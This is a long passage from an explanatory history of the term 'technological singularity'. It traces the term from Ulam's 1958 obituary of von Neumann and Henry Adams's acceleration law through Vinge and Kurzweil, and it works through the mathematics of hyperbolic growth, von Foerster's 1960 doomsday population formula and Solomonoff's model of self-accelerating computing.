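# The technological singularity before and after Kurzweil: a history of the word and its meanings

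## What the word means and what is being asked

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a supposed break in human history that technology would cause. Writers who use the term disagree about what would break. Some mean that technical progress would become too fast for people to follow. Others mean that the human monopoly on high intelligence would end once machines, or altered humans, could think better than anyone alive today. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, made the word widely known with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

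Both the word and the main ideas predate Kurzweil. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). I. J. Good, a British statistician, described machines that design better machines in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, attached the word to superhuman intelligence in 1983. The claim that the meaning moved from quantity (ever faster progress) to quality (a different kind of mind) holds for only some pairs of authors. It holds between Heinz von Foerster, whose 1960 population formula became infinite on a given date, and Vinge. It is weaker between Ulam and Vinge, because Ulam already wrote of changes in how people live. Between Vinge and Kurzweil, the emphasis moves partly back to quantity, in the form of curves that anyone can plot.

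### Three ways of coming first

The claim that the concept predates Kurzweil could mean that someone before him used the word, had the idea, or combined its parts into the version his readers know.

The record is clearest for the word itself. Ulam, in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge began using the word a quarter of a century later. In a 2001 interview, quoted under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The dictionary has no citation older than *Omni*, and the search for one continues.

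Careful authors have confused these dates. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, credited Vinge with coining the word. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quoted Ulam's sentence in his introduction and a few paragraphs later credited the coinage to Vinge's 1993 essay. EBSCO's reference article *Technological singularity* dates von Neumann's use of the word to 1958, but he died in 1957. Part of the confusion clears up if the noun and the phrase are dated separately. Ulam used "singularity" in print in 1958, and Vinge coined "technological singularity" in 1982.

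An older candidate comes from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. In an 1873 essay quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he wrote of "singular points" in nature and in human life, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside or a word that sets the world fighting. At such a point, a cause too small to notice decides a large outcome, and prediction becomes impossible. Maxwell thus used the mathematical term and linked it to the limits of prediction, but his singular points can occur at any time in history and don't require technology.

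It is hard to say who first had the idea of the singularity, because the word covers several ideas. In a 1951 passage that Transpolitica also quotes, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control, but he did not call this a singularity. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* mentions Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) as a prophecy of machine ascendancy, and Singularity Weblog's list of seventeen definitions, in rough order of date, starts in 1847. With a loose enough definition, the idea can be dated almost as early as one likes. Asking who came first only makes sense for one idea at a time, such as accelerating progress or machines that improve machines.

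*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined most of the parts. It describes accelerating technology, minds greater than human, a runaway in which such minds create still greater ones, and a future that present-day people cannot foresee. It also quotes both Ulam and Good as forerunners. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, published a book on the subject, *The Spike*, in 1997. Kurzweil's contribution was to tie these ideas to a large collection of exponential curves and to a date. A website of Kurzweil's writings reprints Vinge's essay under the title *What is the Singularity?* Yet a 2011 *New Yorker* piece, cited in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, presented the moment when artificial intelligence matches humankind as what Kurzweil "calls 'the Singularity'".

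The popular picture of the singularity combines ideas that do not fit together easily. Yudkowsky sorted the literature into three schools, which he named Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. He argued that their modest versions support one another but their strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's computing trend to 2099 assumes that the curve stays smooth after machines become more intelligent than people. This contradicts both the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can foresee what a more intelligent mind will do and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim that progress would outpace the earlier trend.

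### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The usual example is 1/x at x = 0. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at zero because division by zero is undefined. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The absolute value of x is zero at x = 0, but its graph is a V with no slope at the corner, and mathematicians count that corner as a singularity too.

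Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, relied on this wider sense to explain his choice of word. He noted that the function loses some regular property and that nothing need become infinite. SF Encyclopedia gives only the narrower sense, a graph that veers off towards infinity. Sandberg thought the association with infinity had done harm, because it led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve an infinite quantity and to dismiss it as unphysical. The rate of progress goes to infinity in only one of the nine meanings he collected, and he found few people, if any, who thought this plausible.

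Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", a technical term in the theory of complex numbers for something worse than a blow-up to infinity. A simpler case is 1/z, whose size grows without limit as the complex number z approaches zero from any direction. Multiplying 1/z by z removes the singularity, leaving the constant 1. A singularity that can be removed by multiplying by some power of z is called a pole.

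Now consider e^(1/z). No power of z cures it, and its behaviour depends on the direction of approach:

- From the right, along the positive real numbers, the function explodes. At z = 0.1 it is already about 22,000.
- From the left it dies away. At z = −0.1 it is about 0.00005.
- Along the imaginary axis its size stays at exactly 1, while its value runs round a circle faster and faster.

The function takes every complex value except zero infinitely often in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, by a theorem of Émile Picard. It therefore has no limit at this essential singularity, whereas a function approaching a pole tends to infinity.

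Taken strictly, Ulam's phrase would mean a point at which history has no limiting state, not even an infinite one. Nobody can tell from a paraphrase whether von Neumann meant it strictly or whether "essential" was just the ordinary English adjective. Ulam was certainly fond of mathematical language. On the next page of the obituary he compared von Neumann's way of forecasting political events to "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined, though not through an essential singularity.

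The physical sense is related but less settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a spacetime singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. By the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular, roughly, if it contains a path, such as that of a falling observer, that ends after a finite length and cannot be extended. Black holes typically have a singularity at their centre, which Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Black Holes* describes as having infinite density and zero volume. Many physicists conclude that general relativity fails at that point, rather than that matter there is actually infinitely dense.

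The singularity lies inside the event horizon, which is the boundary of the region from which nothing, not even light, can escape. An outside observer receives no signal from within the horizon, although a falling astronaut might cross it without noticing anything odd. Physicists also have to prove separately that each exists. Roger Penrose's 1965 theorem shows that some paths must end, but it does not by itself show that a horizon surrounds them.

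In *Omni*, Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and called it impenetrable. The centre is a good image for a place where known rules stop applying, but the horizon keeps outsiders from learning what lies beyond, so Yudkowsky called Vinge's position the Event Horizon. The black hole is Vinge's addition, since Ulam's sentence contains no physics.

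### Quantity and quality

Quantitative change is an increase or decrease in something that stays the same in kind, such as speed, population or computing power. Qualitative change is a change in kind. In writing about the Singularity, this can be a change in the minds that drive progress, in the human way of life, or in how well people can understand the future. One of these changes can happen without the others, so an author who asserts one need not accept the rest.

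Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, wrote that the Singularity "would be qualitatively different from tech advances of the past" because the most intelligent actors afterwards would be beyond us. The past advances he named, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, transformed the human way of life about as thoroughly as anything has, but for Vinge they fall short because human minds remained in charge throughout. Ulam's sentence, on the other hand, concerns "the mode of human life" and does not mention new minds. Kurzweil's 2005 definition is likewise based on a pace of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, although superhuman machines play a large part in the rest of his book.

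Understanding is a different matter again, because it depends on who is trying to understand. Marc Stiegler, in a story published in the magazine *Analog* in 1989, described Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Here people lose their grip on events with no superhuman mind in sight. The opposite case is possible too. Vinge reported the hope of some enthusiasts that people who gradually amplified their own intelligence would find the Singularity as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions. They would have new minds and, as far as they were concerned, no loss of understanding. (Vinge himself doubted that this route would be safe if it happened abruptly.)

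An older thesis in philosophy holds that a change in quantity can become a change in quality. In the section of *Science of Logic* on "real measure", G. W. F. Hegel described a "nodal line", along which a quantity rises or falls for a long time without altering what a thing is, until at certain points a small further step produces a thing of another kind. Friedrich Engels later made this a general law of nature and history, the transformation of quantity into quality. Boiling water became its stock example, since water heated from 20 to 99 degrees is still liquid, but at 100, under ordinary pressure, it turns to steam. Philosophers have disagreed about how much of this to accept. Hibben (1902), in *Hegel's Logic*, made the modest claim that at least some differences in quantity have marked equivalents in quality, while McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, thought Hegel's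 whole treatment of measure invalid. Hibben's claim is enough to show that a writer who plots only a rising curve may still expect a change in kind somewhere along it. But it doesn't help locate that change, and nobody has an instrument that does for technology what a thermometer does for water.

The curves have two main shapes. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows, so the formula gives an infinite value at a definite date. This is called a finite-time singularity. Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, though most people now associate the word with Kurzweil's exponentials. Those who fit curves with a finite-time singularity seldom believe that the quantity will become infinite. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who studied such curves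 in world population and economic data in 2001, called singularities mathematical idealisations. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", much as in a phase transition (boiling is an example).

### The authors by date

Each writer below defined the supposed break in their own way. Dates are for first publication, with later restatements noted where they matter.

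| Year | Author | Name for the break | What is supposed to happen | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Ulam, reporting von Neumann | "essential singularity" | Technology accelerates until human affairs cannot continue in their known form | Quantity (pace), leading to a new way of life |
| 1960 | Von Foerster and colleagues | "Doomsday" | A formula for world population becomes infinite on a date | Quantity |
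| 1965 | Good | "intelligence explosion" | An ultraintelligent machine designs better machines, and human intelligence falls far behind | Minds |
| 1983, 1993 | Vinge | "singularity", later "the Singularity" | Technology creates intelligence greater than human | Minds and understanding |
| 1989 | Stiegler | "Singularity" | Technology changes too fast for people to keep up | Quantity (pace), leading to a loss of understanding |
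| 1997 | Broderick | "the Spike" | An unprecedented upheaval arrives around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030 | Quantity (pace), leading to a loss of understanding |
| 2001 | Johansen and Sornette | "finite-time singularity" | Curves for population and the economy point to a change of regime | Quantity, as the sign of an unspecified change in kind |
| 2005, 2024 | Kurzweil | "the Singularity" | Exponential progress irreversibly transforms human life, with 2045 as the date in both books | Quantity (pace and computing power), leading to a new way of life |

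## Von Neumann, Ulam and accelerating technology

### Henry Adams and the law of squares

Half a century before Ulam's obituary, the American historian Henry Adams argued that history was accelerating and that this would carry human thought into a new state. He made the argument in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography that he dated 1904. Adams had the autobiography printed in 1907, and the Massachusetts Historical Society published that text as the *Education* in 1918. He worked the idea out arithmetically in an essay of 1 January 1909, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*.

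In the earlier piece, Adams wrote that the useful power the world drew from coal had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked the rate against steamships. A traveller in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He expected a break because he doubted that minds could keep up, although exponential growth like this does not in itself imply a break at any date. He thought that the average mind could no longer understand the problems of science in 1900, and that mathematics would fail if complexity went on doubling. Another generation at the same pace would need "a new social mind", and thought would have to enter "a new phase subject to new laws".

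The word "phase" came from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are three phases of one substance. The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had found a rule for how phases coexist. If a mixture has C components and P phases in equilibrium, then F = C − P + 2, where F is the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary independently. Ice floating in pure water has one component and two phases, so F is 1, and the pressure determines the temperature. The formula does not include time, and Adams admitted that Gibbs's phase "was not the Phase of History". He mainly took from chemistry the picture of a substance that changes state at a critical point.

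Adams then matched the physical variables to historical ones. Attraction, the pull of nature's forces on human minds, replaced pressure. Acceleration replaced temperature, and volume stayed as it was. In this scheme, a society that speeds up changes into something else at a critical point. Adams thought acceleration had driven society to that point, "as though it were heat impelling water to explode as steam", between 1500 and 1700, when European thought passed from theology to mechanics.

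Adams also distinguished a change of speed from a change of direction. He counted the move from many gods to one, around the year 500, as an acceleration because it had only concentrated religious thought. The change of direction came in Galileo's century. This is close to the distinction between quantitative and qualitative change, and Adams used one to explain the other.

Adams supposed that the average motion of thought in each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before, and he tried the values 6, 36 and 1,296. The next square, 1,679,616, was practically a vertical line on his graph. The lengths of the phases follow the inverse rule, so each phase lasts the square root of the one before. Adams worked through the version in which the mechanical phase ends in 1900. He gave only the final date for the version in which it lasts a century longer, so the table includes the steps he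 left out.

| Phase | Length if the mechanical phase ends in 1900 | End | Length if it ends in 2000 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300² = 90,000 years | 1600 | 400² = 160,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 | 400 years | 2000 |
| Electric | √300, about 17.5 years in Adams's rounding | 1917 | √400 = 20 years | 2020 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, about 4 years | 1921 | √20, about 4.5 years | about 2025 |

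The ethereal phase is named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time believed filled space. Thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" when the phase ended, in 1921 or about 2025.

These dates depend on Adams's choice of the year as his unit. The 300 years of the mechanical phase are also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so the electric phase would last 60 months, or five years, instead of seventeen. Measured in centuries, the mechanical phase has length 3, and the electric phase would last √3 centuries, or 173 years. The result of a law of nature can't depend on the choice of unit. Adams seems to have made this mistake by borrowing from the inverse-square law of gravitation, in which a force depends on the square of a distance. The choice of unit does no harm there, but it does when one squares the force itself or takes the square root of a duration.

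The series also doesn't have to end. The successive square roots of 4.2 are about 2, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. The lengths approach one year but never fall below it, so the phases could continue forever without converging on a date. They would converge if each phase lasted half as long as the one before. Starting from 1600, 300 + 150 + 75 and so on adds up to 600 years, which leads to 2200. Adams ended the series at 1921 because he had reached his last phase. He regarded thought about the ether as thought about thought, and he could imagine only pure mathematics and metaphysics in that phase.

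Adams did not take the figures very seriously. He wrote that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and in the earlier chapter he said that any other formula would do as well as the formula of squares. His arithmetic was bad, but the link between acceleration and a change of phase needs only a critical point somewhere on the curve. He was vague about what lay past the last critical point. The current of thought might stop, in a long stationary period such as John Stuart Mill had foreseen. If people went on to control cosmic forces, the result might be as surprising as a worm's change into a butterfly.

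Adams also saw that creatures living before such a change would be poor judges of it. An ape of a hundred thousand years ago, asked how it would like to improve, might have wanted to swim like a fish or fly like a bird, but it could not have wished to become a mathematician. The American of the year 2000 would likewise think "in complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind", although he still had in mind a human being taught by new forces, not a machine.

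There is no sign that von Neumann or Ulam knew of any of this. When Ulam recalled von Neumann's reading in history, he mentioned Gibbon's *Decline and Fall* but not Adams.

### One conversation

The sentence that brought the word "singularity" into the subject is near the bottom of page 5 of Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, among anecdotes about von Neumann's character. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. The singularity sentence, which begins "One conversation centered on", has no quotation marks. Ulam does not say where the conversation took place, who else was there, or when it happened in the 25 years he had known von Neumann. The concern with technology suggests the period after the atomic bomb, but that is a guess.

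Ulam describes the topic as "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", and adds that this "gives the appearance of approaching" the singularity. A writer reporting someone else's opinion would normally add "he thought" or use the past tense, but Ulam does neither. The clause could be von Neumann's view, a view the two men shared, or Ulam's own comment on their conversation.

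The clause is also cautious. Ulam writes of an appearance, gives no date and does not predict that the singularity will happen. Human affairs "as we know them" could not continue beyond it, which leaves room for human affairs of some unfamiliar kind. Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, read it more darkly: the singularity could be another name for doomsday, and nothing before it would allow anyone to predict it. Ulam's sentence mentions neither war nor extinction, but von Neumann's opinions lend this reading some support. On the next page Ulam recalls that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam was glad to report that von Neumann had been wrong, and blamed the error on a too exclusively rational view of history, perhaps due to game theory.

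Either von Neumann or Ulam may have supplied the word "singularity". Both were mathematicians and would have known its technical meaning. Ulam's "analytic continuation" comes from the same branch of mathematics as the essential singularity, so he was already using such images as he wrote, which is some evidence that the word was his. But a few lines below the disputed sentence, Ulam says that von Neumann liked to make ironical remarks on historical and social matters "with a mathematician's formulation". A joke about history heading for an essential singularity would fit that description very well.

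In letters filed with a draft at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) discuss the obituary before it was printed. Ulam sent the first draft to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the institute's director, on 30 December 1957 and apologised that he had written it in haste and not yet corrected it. The draft already contains the singularity sentence as he later published it, although he revised other wording, including mathematical terms. "Analytic prolongation" became "continuation", and the "divination" of new truths that he credited to certain mathematicians became "intuition". Oppenheimer, who had known von Neumann well, replied on 9 January that he would not change a word.

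This rules out the possibility that an editor wrote or changed the sentence, but it can't establish what von Neumann said in a private conversation. Oppenheimer approved the article as a whole, without mentioning this passage. The fairest attribution credits Ulam with the printed phrase and von Neumann with discussing the subject. Von Neumann may have used the word too, but the only evidence is his friend Ulam's summary, written within eleven months of von Neumann's death.

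### What von Neumann thought was accelerating

Von Neumann published his own account of accelerating technology. In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to describe the next 25 years for a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", according to The Free Press. Most contributors were cheerful, but von Neumann (1955) wrote in *Can we survive technology?* that the world was in a rapidly maturing crisis.

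Von Neumann thought the industrial revolution had consisted of three things: more and cheaper energy, easier control of human actions and reactions, and faster communication. Each made the other two more effective. He argued that people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, so armies, companies and states grew to cover larger areas. Most activities did not take less time because human reaction times and habits set their pace, and these had not changed.

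Suppose a government needs its orders to arrive within a day. If its couriers cover 100 kilometres a day, it can run a territory that extends 100 kilometres from the capital. An aircraft flying at 850 kilometres an hour covers about 20,000 kilometres in a day, and no two places on earth are much further apart than that. Faster transport therefore increases the territory a government can run only until that territory covers the whole earth.

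Von Neumann wrote that the evolution of technology was still accelerating. The limit he saw was the loss of a "safety factor", the spare room into which earlier generations had spread the tensions that progress created. The effect appeared first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to serve as military units, and nuclear weapons then left too little time for any plausible defence. A minor invention might now decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

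The later parts of the essay, reprinted with comments in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), extend the argument from weapons to useful inventions. Von Neumann's most striking example was climate control. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He suggested that people might also melt ice fields deliberately, by spreading a thin coloured layer over them to make them reflect less sunlight, at a cost comparable to that of building a railway system. Measures in the Arctic could alter the weather in temperate countries, so each nation's affairs would be tied to every other's more thoroughly than they had been by the threat of war.

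Von Neumann saw no way to stop technological progress. He thought useful and dangerous techniques were too closely related to ban only the dangerous ones. A ban would also have to be enforced worldwide, and an authority strong enough to do that could exist only once international problems had been resolved. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and he recommended patience, flexibility, intelligence and a long series of small, correct decisions. He took some comfort from the fact that humanity had survived similar tests before.

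Von Neumann thought energy might be free within a few decades and climate control was likely in about the same time, but Fabius Maximus points out that neither had arrived more than sixty years later. His argument that the world was running out of room does not depend on either forecast, only on fast communications, large effects and a planet of fixed size.

Von Neumann wrote in the essay that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end, or what state of affairs would follow it. This is close in spirit to the point Ulam described, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, though von Neumann called it a crisis and did not use the word "singularity". He was one of the chief designers of the modern computer, and the essay describes machines with 10,000 vacuum tubes that performed millions of operations a second and made only a few errors a day or week. He expected them to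 run factories and help with planning, but did not suggest that they would think. His whole argument about territory assumes that people will go on reacting and deciding at the speed they always have.

Ulam's sentence therefore has a quantitative part, the ever accelerating progress of technology, and a qualitative part. The qualitative part includes the "changes in the mode of human life" and the break they lead up to, after which familiar human affairs could not continue. Neither part involves a superhuman mind. Vinge later remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, and the *Fortune* essay supports his reading. Adams had gone further in 1904, when he wrote that society would need a new mind.

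### How a paraphrase became a quotation

Vinge quoted the sentence in his 1993 essay and correctly presented it as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, as JF Ptak Science Books (2014) notes. Many later writers have left Ulam out or treated him as merely passing on von Neumann's words.

People usually alter the quotation by cutting its opening words, "One conversation centered on". This leaves an incomplete sentence, so they have to fix the grammar. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Smith found a version in an article by Rob Toews that drops the word "which" and changes "gives" to "give". The article presented the resulting sentence as von Neumann's own, from 1958. Smith corrected the attribution and noted that von Neumann was dead by then.

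Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* mentions Ulam, but says he attributed the quotation to von Neumann "in a 1958 conversation", which would have been after von Neumann's death. It also replaces "changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis. This omission changes the meaning more than the wrong date does, because it leaves accelerating technology as the only thing approaching the singularity.

Sources that copy Ulam's wording exactly can still mislead readers about whose words they are. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* keeps his wording from "the ever accelerating progress" onwards, but introduces it as something von Neumann "warned of". The same page describes von Neumann speaking of an approaching "event horizon" in the 1950s, although Vinge introduced the black-hole imagery. Backreaction (2014), a physics blog, copies the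 whole sentence, including its opening words, and names Ulam as its author, but two sentences later calls it "the above Von Neumann quote".

These slips are understandable, because von Neumann is more famous than Ulam and a warning from a designer of the computer carries more weight than a colleague's recollection of a talk. But the misquotation makes the early history seem more certain than it is. It presents an undated conversation as a public statement and Ulam's wording as von Neumann's. It also suggests that the field began with a considered thesis about the singularity, but von Neumann's considered thesis, in *Fortune*, was about a planet that had become too small.

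No printed use of "singularity" for a break in human history is known between Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and Vinge's panel in 1982. The usual accounts go directly from Ulam to Vinge, and Backreaction omits even Vinge's *Omni* article, dating his use of the term to 1993. Ulam was writing for mathematicians, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, and most of them probably read the obituary for its discussion of set theory and operators. In the meantime, other writers developed related ideas under other names, starting with von Foerster and his colleagues in 1960.

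## Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois. In November 1960, he and two colleagues in electrical engineering, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a formula to two thousand years of world population, and on that Friday the formula gave an infinite number of people. They mentioned in passing the "interesting singularity" on that date, but unlike Ulam, they meant only the formula's behaviour.

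### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose a quantity N grows at a rate, dN/dt, proportional to its size. Then dN/dt = kN, where k is a constant. Dividing by N and integrating gives N = N₀e^(kt), where N₀ is the starting amount. N always takes 0.69/k years to double, so it never becomes infinite.

Now suppose that each unit contributes more growth when there are more units around it. The simplest equation of this kind is dN/dt = kN². Dividing by N² and integrating gives 1/N₀ − 1/N = kt, and therefore

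N = N₀ / (1 − kN₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at T = 1/(kN₀), and N becomes infinite. Rewriting the formula as N = N₀T/(T − t) shows that N doubles each time half the remaining years before T pass.

If the first doubling takes 64 years, the second takes 32, the third 16, and so on. The infinite sum 64 + 32 + 16 + … equals 128, so T is 128 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The table compares this curve with an exponential one that has the same first doubling.

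| Years elapsed | Hyperbolic growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 2 | 2 |
| 96 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 112 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 120 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 127 | 128 | 3.96 |
| 128 | infinite | 4 |

Growth becomes infinite at a finite time for any exponent above 1, not only for 2. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec solved the equation dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1. His solution, x = (n/(n − t))^n, becomes infinite at t = n, which is t = 1 for an exponent of 2 and t = 100 for an exponent of 1.01. The infinity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and x stays finite at all times.

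These two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart by fitting curves to data. At t = 1, the exponential curve has reached 2.718 and the curve with exponent 1.01 has reached 2.732. Historical statistics are seldom good enough to detect a difference of half a percent, even though only the second curve becomes infinite, at t = 100.

### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster and his co-authors started from exponential growth, which describes a population with unlimited food and no hazards. Biologists usually correct this model by assuming that each individual's "productivity", its birth rate minus its death rate, falls as the population grows. The result is the logistic curve, an S shape that levels off. It describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well, because they compete for a fixed supply of food.

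The three authors thought people were different because they communicate. In game-theory terms, individuals who communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population acts as a single player against nature. A larger coalition might cope better with hazards and improve living conditions, so productivity could rise with numbers. They wrote productivity as a₀N^(1/k), which makes the growth equation dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

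To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from sources such as encyclopedias, almanacs and United Nations publications, covering the period from the time of Christ to 1958. They discarded any that they suspected of copying another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. An exponent of 0.99 makes the growth equation almost exactly dN/dt = kN², and the curve resembles the 64-year example. It gives 1.5 billion people in late 1898, with 128 years to go, and 2.9 billion in late 1962, with 64 years to go.

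The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November, but the paper gives an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, so naming the day of the week was a joke. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The paper explains that the formula fails there because its assumption about communication loses its meaning for the remote past.

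They sided with the optimists who thought technology would keep feeding everyone, and concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." With their figure for the earth's land area, the formula reaches one person per square metre about eleven hours before the population becomes infinite. They proposed preventing this with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the average family at a little over two children.

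### What happened to the population

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) called von Foerster the latest to "cry extinction of the human race", though with scholarly equations rather than mysticism. Scientists argued about the paper for decades. In *Papers on World Population*, Stuart Umpleby lists two batches of letters that *Science* printed in 1961 and a 1962 reply by von Foerster and his two co-authors on the difference between projections and forecasts. In 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported that world population was still ahead of schedule. Umpleby saw the dispute as a clash between demographers, who projected fertility and mortality and assumed that the population would be stable, and natural scientists, who emphasised communication and observed that the population was not stable.

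The natural scientists had some evidence on their side. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others had fitted logistic curves to world population and predicted a ceiling, but the population kept growing past each one, according to Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021) in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*. The doomsday formula was more accurate for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted doomsday. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

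| Date | Formula, in billions | Actual population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Mid-2020 | 29 | 7.8 |
| 7 October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

As of early October 2026, the predicted doomsday is five weeks away. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* (2026) lists it with other predicted apocalypses, including the Mayan calendar's. The formula can already be judged by the population growth rate it implies, which is 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year. That was a believable 1.5 per cent in 1960, but by 2007 it was 5 per cent, close to the highest birth rates recorded for whole countries. To grow that fast, the world as a whole would have needed a birth rate near the record and no deaths.

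Lehman and his co-authors explain the failure with an equation that covers all three kinds of growth. The growth rate per person is r + sN, where r is a basic rate, N is the population, and s measures how population size affects the growth rate. Growth is logistic if s is negative and exponential if s is zero. If s is positive, the equation has a finite-time singularity. They estimate that s was positive for about 12,000 years after the start of agriculture. More people meant more specialists and inventors, and people protected their crops and herds from the predators and diseases that normally hold a species back. In the mid-1960s, s became negative. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) dates the change to about 1966 and finds, in data up to 2023, that growth per person has since fallen roughly linearly with population size.

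The likely causes of the change, according to Lehman and colleagues, are falling child mortality, new contraceptives, women's entry into all kinds of work, and longer education. A shortage of food or room is not among them. The 1960 paper's mistake was to assume that productivity "reflects in a sense the living standard" and would therefore rise as people cooperated on a larger scale. Living standards did rise, but people who were better off chose to have fewer children.

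Population growth also accelerated less smoothly than a single formula suggests. *Global population* (2024) reanalyses data from about 12,000 years ago to 2023 and finds several changes in the pattern of growth, one of them around the fall of the Roman Empire. A curve that fits two thousand years of data well can average out such changes, and it can't be used to predict the next one.

*Footprints to singularity* (2021) tried to avoid the infinity by assuming that growing human impact and knowledge would use up the natural world, turning the runaway growth into a sharp peak followed by a collapse. The model gave, with 80 per cent confidence, a population of 7.0 to 7.5 billion in 2020 and a peak by 2023 of at most 7.6 billion. The actual figure in 2020 was about 7.8 billion, above the model's range, and the population has kept rising. The doomsday formula gave nearly four times the actual figure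 for that year.

### Computers take the place of people

Hyperbolic growth requires a quantity that helps produce more of itself, with increasing returns. As population growth slowed, writers on artificial intelligence proposed computing power as another such quantity. They started from Good's idea of machines that design better machines.

The first to put dates on this with equations seems to have been Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines that match human computer scientists and asked what would happen if people kept buying more of them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending. He made two assumptions:

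- The community grows as fast as money buys machines, so dc/dt = Rx.
- The price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community, so d(ln x)/dt = Ac. In 1985 the price halved about every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733.

The first assumption on its own would produce steady growth at a constant price, and the second on its own would produce an ordinary exponential fall in price at a constant c. Together they form a loop. Dividing the second equation by the first gives x in terms of c, and putting that back into the first gives

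dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The equation again contains a square, so c becomes infinite at a finite time for any positive spending. Solomonoff gave 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Exact integration gives values about a tenth of a year lower.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the process less than five times as long.

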